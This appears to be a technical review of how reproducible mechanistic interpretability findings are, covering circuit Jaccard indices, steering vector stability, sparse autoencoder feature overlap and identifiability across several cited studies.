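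If two circuits each contain a share $p$ of all possible edges, chosen at random, their expected index is about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.18 for circuits that keep 31% of the edges and 0.014 for circuits that keep 2.8%, so the same index can be close to chance in one model and far above it in another. Random edges are also an easy baseline to beat, because most edges are never selected by discovery methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examined 330 circuits for one task in gpt2-small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges appeared in any of them. Two random circuits of 100 edges would have an index of about 0.002 if drawn from all the edges, but about 0.12 if drawn from those 464.

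### Steering vectors from different examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many examples a stable steering vector needs. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun built a reference vector from 500 contrasting pairs in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun then computed vectors from random subsamples of 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 subsamples at each size. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough, and used 250 in the other experiments.

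These cosines are higher than they would be between vectors from independent samples, because every subsample comes from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if the pairs had no common direction, a vector from $n$ of the $N$ pairs would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/N}$ with the reference, which is 0.45 for 100 pairs out of 500.

A simple model gives an idea of how large the inflation is. Suppose each pair's difference is a true direction of length one plus independent noise with an average squared length of $r$. Averaging over $n$ pairs reduces the noise to $r/n$. In a space with many dimensions, the expected cosines are then approximately

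$$\text{subsample and reference: } \sqrt{\frac{1 + r/N}{1 + r/n}} \qquad \text{two separate samples: } \frac{1}{1 + r/n}$$

A cosine of 0.9 between the vector from 100 pairs and the 500-pair reference implies that $r$ is about 31. Vectors from two separate samples of 100 pairs would then have a cosine of 0.76. A cosine of 0.95 between the vector from 150 pairs and the reference corresponds to 0.86 between separate samples of 150. Many of the behaviours did better than these values, but a researcher who wants to know whether a second team would find the same vector should compare vectors from separate sets of pairs.

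Behaviours that were easier to steer also needed fewer pairs. Their individual differences pointed in more similar directions, so $r$ was probably smaller.

### Autoencoders with similar scores

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four types of autoencoder. The table shows their results for BatchTopK autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations, and a value of 1 means it predicts as well as it did with the original activations.

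| Training tokens | Loss recovered, compared with the reference | Features with the same partner in both matchings | Shared features (strict rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −0.007 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | −0.002 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | −0.002 | 83.5% | 28.9% |

An autoencoder trained on 1% of the data came within 0.007 of the reference's score but shared only one feature in 45 with it. Several other scores, though not all, were also close to the reference's or changed with no clear trend. One exception was a test of removing the model's knowledge of one subject, where the autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.047 lower than the reference (p = 0.005).

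The third column makes the autoencoders look more alike than they are. If every feature's encoder and decoder vectors were identical, the two matchings would always agree, even between two sets of random features. The strict rule avoids this problem, but its results depend on the threshold. For BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, 73% of features were shared with a minimum cosine of 0.3, 49% with 0.5 and 18% with 0.7.

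Two autoencoders trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds would not match perfectly, so the 28.9% should not be judged against 100%. A second reference run is needed to show how well they would match. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on identical data shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

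Shared starting weights may also have raised the overlap. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and two of them have the same index in both autoencoders. This would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with independent seeds would probably have agreed less.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits depend on the prompts. They used gpt2-small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three standard tasks: identifying who receives an object in a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one edge carried its activation from an altered prompt. It averages these estimates over a dataset and builds a circuit from the most important edges.

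They made 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task, used each one to find a circuit, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Error, bootstrap | Jaccard, bootstrap | Error, new datasets | Jaccard, new datasets |
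|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Recipient | Llama | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Recipient | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Recipient | gpt2-small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Verb agreement | Llama | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Verb agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
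| Verb agreement | gpt2-small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The average index was 0.56 for bootstrap datasets and 0.79 for new ones. These averages cover eight combinations, since the tables leave out gpt2-small on the later-year task. Two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.56 and about 88% at 0.79.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only one of the eight combinations passes. But a fixed threshold penalizes small circuits, because replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. The circuits they found for Llama Instruct on the recipient task had between 3 and 12 edges. It also makes little sense to ask whether a circuit is stable if it gives the wrong answer on two thirds of the prompts.

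### What the missing 37% of prompts can explain

A bootstrap dataset of $n$ prompts leaves out any given prompt with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so it contains about 63% of the distinct prompts. Two bootstrap datasets have about 40% of the original prompts in common. This partial overlap might explain the low index.

For a method that averages edge scores, it probably explains very little. If an edge's score has variance $\sigma^2$ between prompts, its average over a bootstrap dataset of $n$ prompts varies around the original average with variance almost exactly $\sigma^2/n$. The average over $n$ new prompts varies around the true average by the same amount. Circuits from bootstrap datasets should therefore differ from one another about as much as circuits from new datasets of the same size, which need not share any prompts.

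Resampling makes each circuit less accurate. Its edge scores contain the sampling error of both the original dataset and the resample, so their variance around the true averages is $2\sigma^2/n$, as if the researcher had used half as many prompts. This could raise the circuit error somewhat, but is very unlikely to raise it from 0.15 to 0.66, as in Llama on the recipient task. The original and new datasets probably also differ in size or content, in which case the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 doesn't measure the effect of resampling. A fairer comparison would use new datasets of the same size and from the same source as the original.

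The instability itself is still plausible. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge effects in gpt2-small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a faster gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is enough for edges near the cut-off to drop in and out of the circuit.

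### Sampling noise and rival explanations

More data reduces this kind of noise. In the steering example with $r = 31$, the expected cosine between directions estimated from separate samples rises from 0.76 with 100 pairs to 0.93 with 400 and 0.98 with 1,600. But more data can't help if several explanations are equally good. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria, such as reproducing the model's answers with few edges, and non-identifiable if others satisfy them too.

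*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives the clearest demonstration, using networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate. Several circuits reproduced such a network's behaviour without errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Sampling noise did not contribute to either result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

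Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on less data will eventually find the same features as those trained on all of it, under conditions that include training reaching the best solution and there being only one best solution, apart from the order of the features. The second condition is an identifiability assumption, which more data cannot make true.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) show in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* how autoencoders trained with different seeds can find different features. They generated artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Any two different directions in a plane are enough to describe every point in it, so an autoencoder has many ways to represent those 20 features. Across seeds, the other 80 features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter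 of the time.

Something similar may happen in real models. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The unstable features from different seeds covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise, but removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so stability can reveal a problem that AutoInterp scores miss.

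Méloux and colleagues point out that low agreement between runs doesn't prove non-identifiability, since the cause may be a small dataset or a crude approximation. High agreement is also possible without identifiability, because a method with no random steps would return the same circuit every time if it had unlimited prompts, even if ten others worked equally well. The index of 1.00 for gpt2-small on verb agreement shows that EAP-IG keeps choosing the same circuit, but not whether that circuit is the only good one.

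Changing the method while keeping the data fixed is a better way to look for alternatives. On the later-year task in Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven variants of their method, six of which had an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Two of these six found circuits with 28 and 10 edges. The reported index of 0.086 means that these two circuits shared only three edges. For steering, Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, which produced vectors with different directions but similar average performance. Venkatesh and Kurapath reached a similar conclusion with different extraction methods.

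Researchers can also test each circuit on the other runs' data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. For each range of word frequency, it extracted circuits from three separate sets of sequences. In the largest model, the average index within a frequency range was 0.39, and 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet a circuit was about as accurate on another set's sequences as on its own, and the ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Keeping only the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so some of the variation was probably extraction noise.

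However, circuits that look different aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices in the analysis and found circuits that did not function alike. The Jaccard index alone can't show whether circuits with little overlap function alike. Matched autoencoder features can also have different effects even when their directions are similar. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore suggests reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity.
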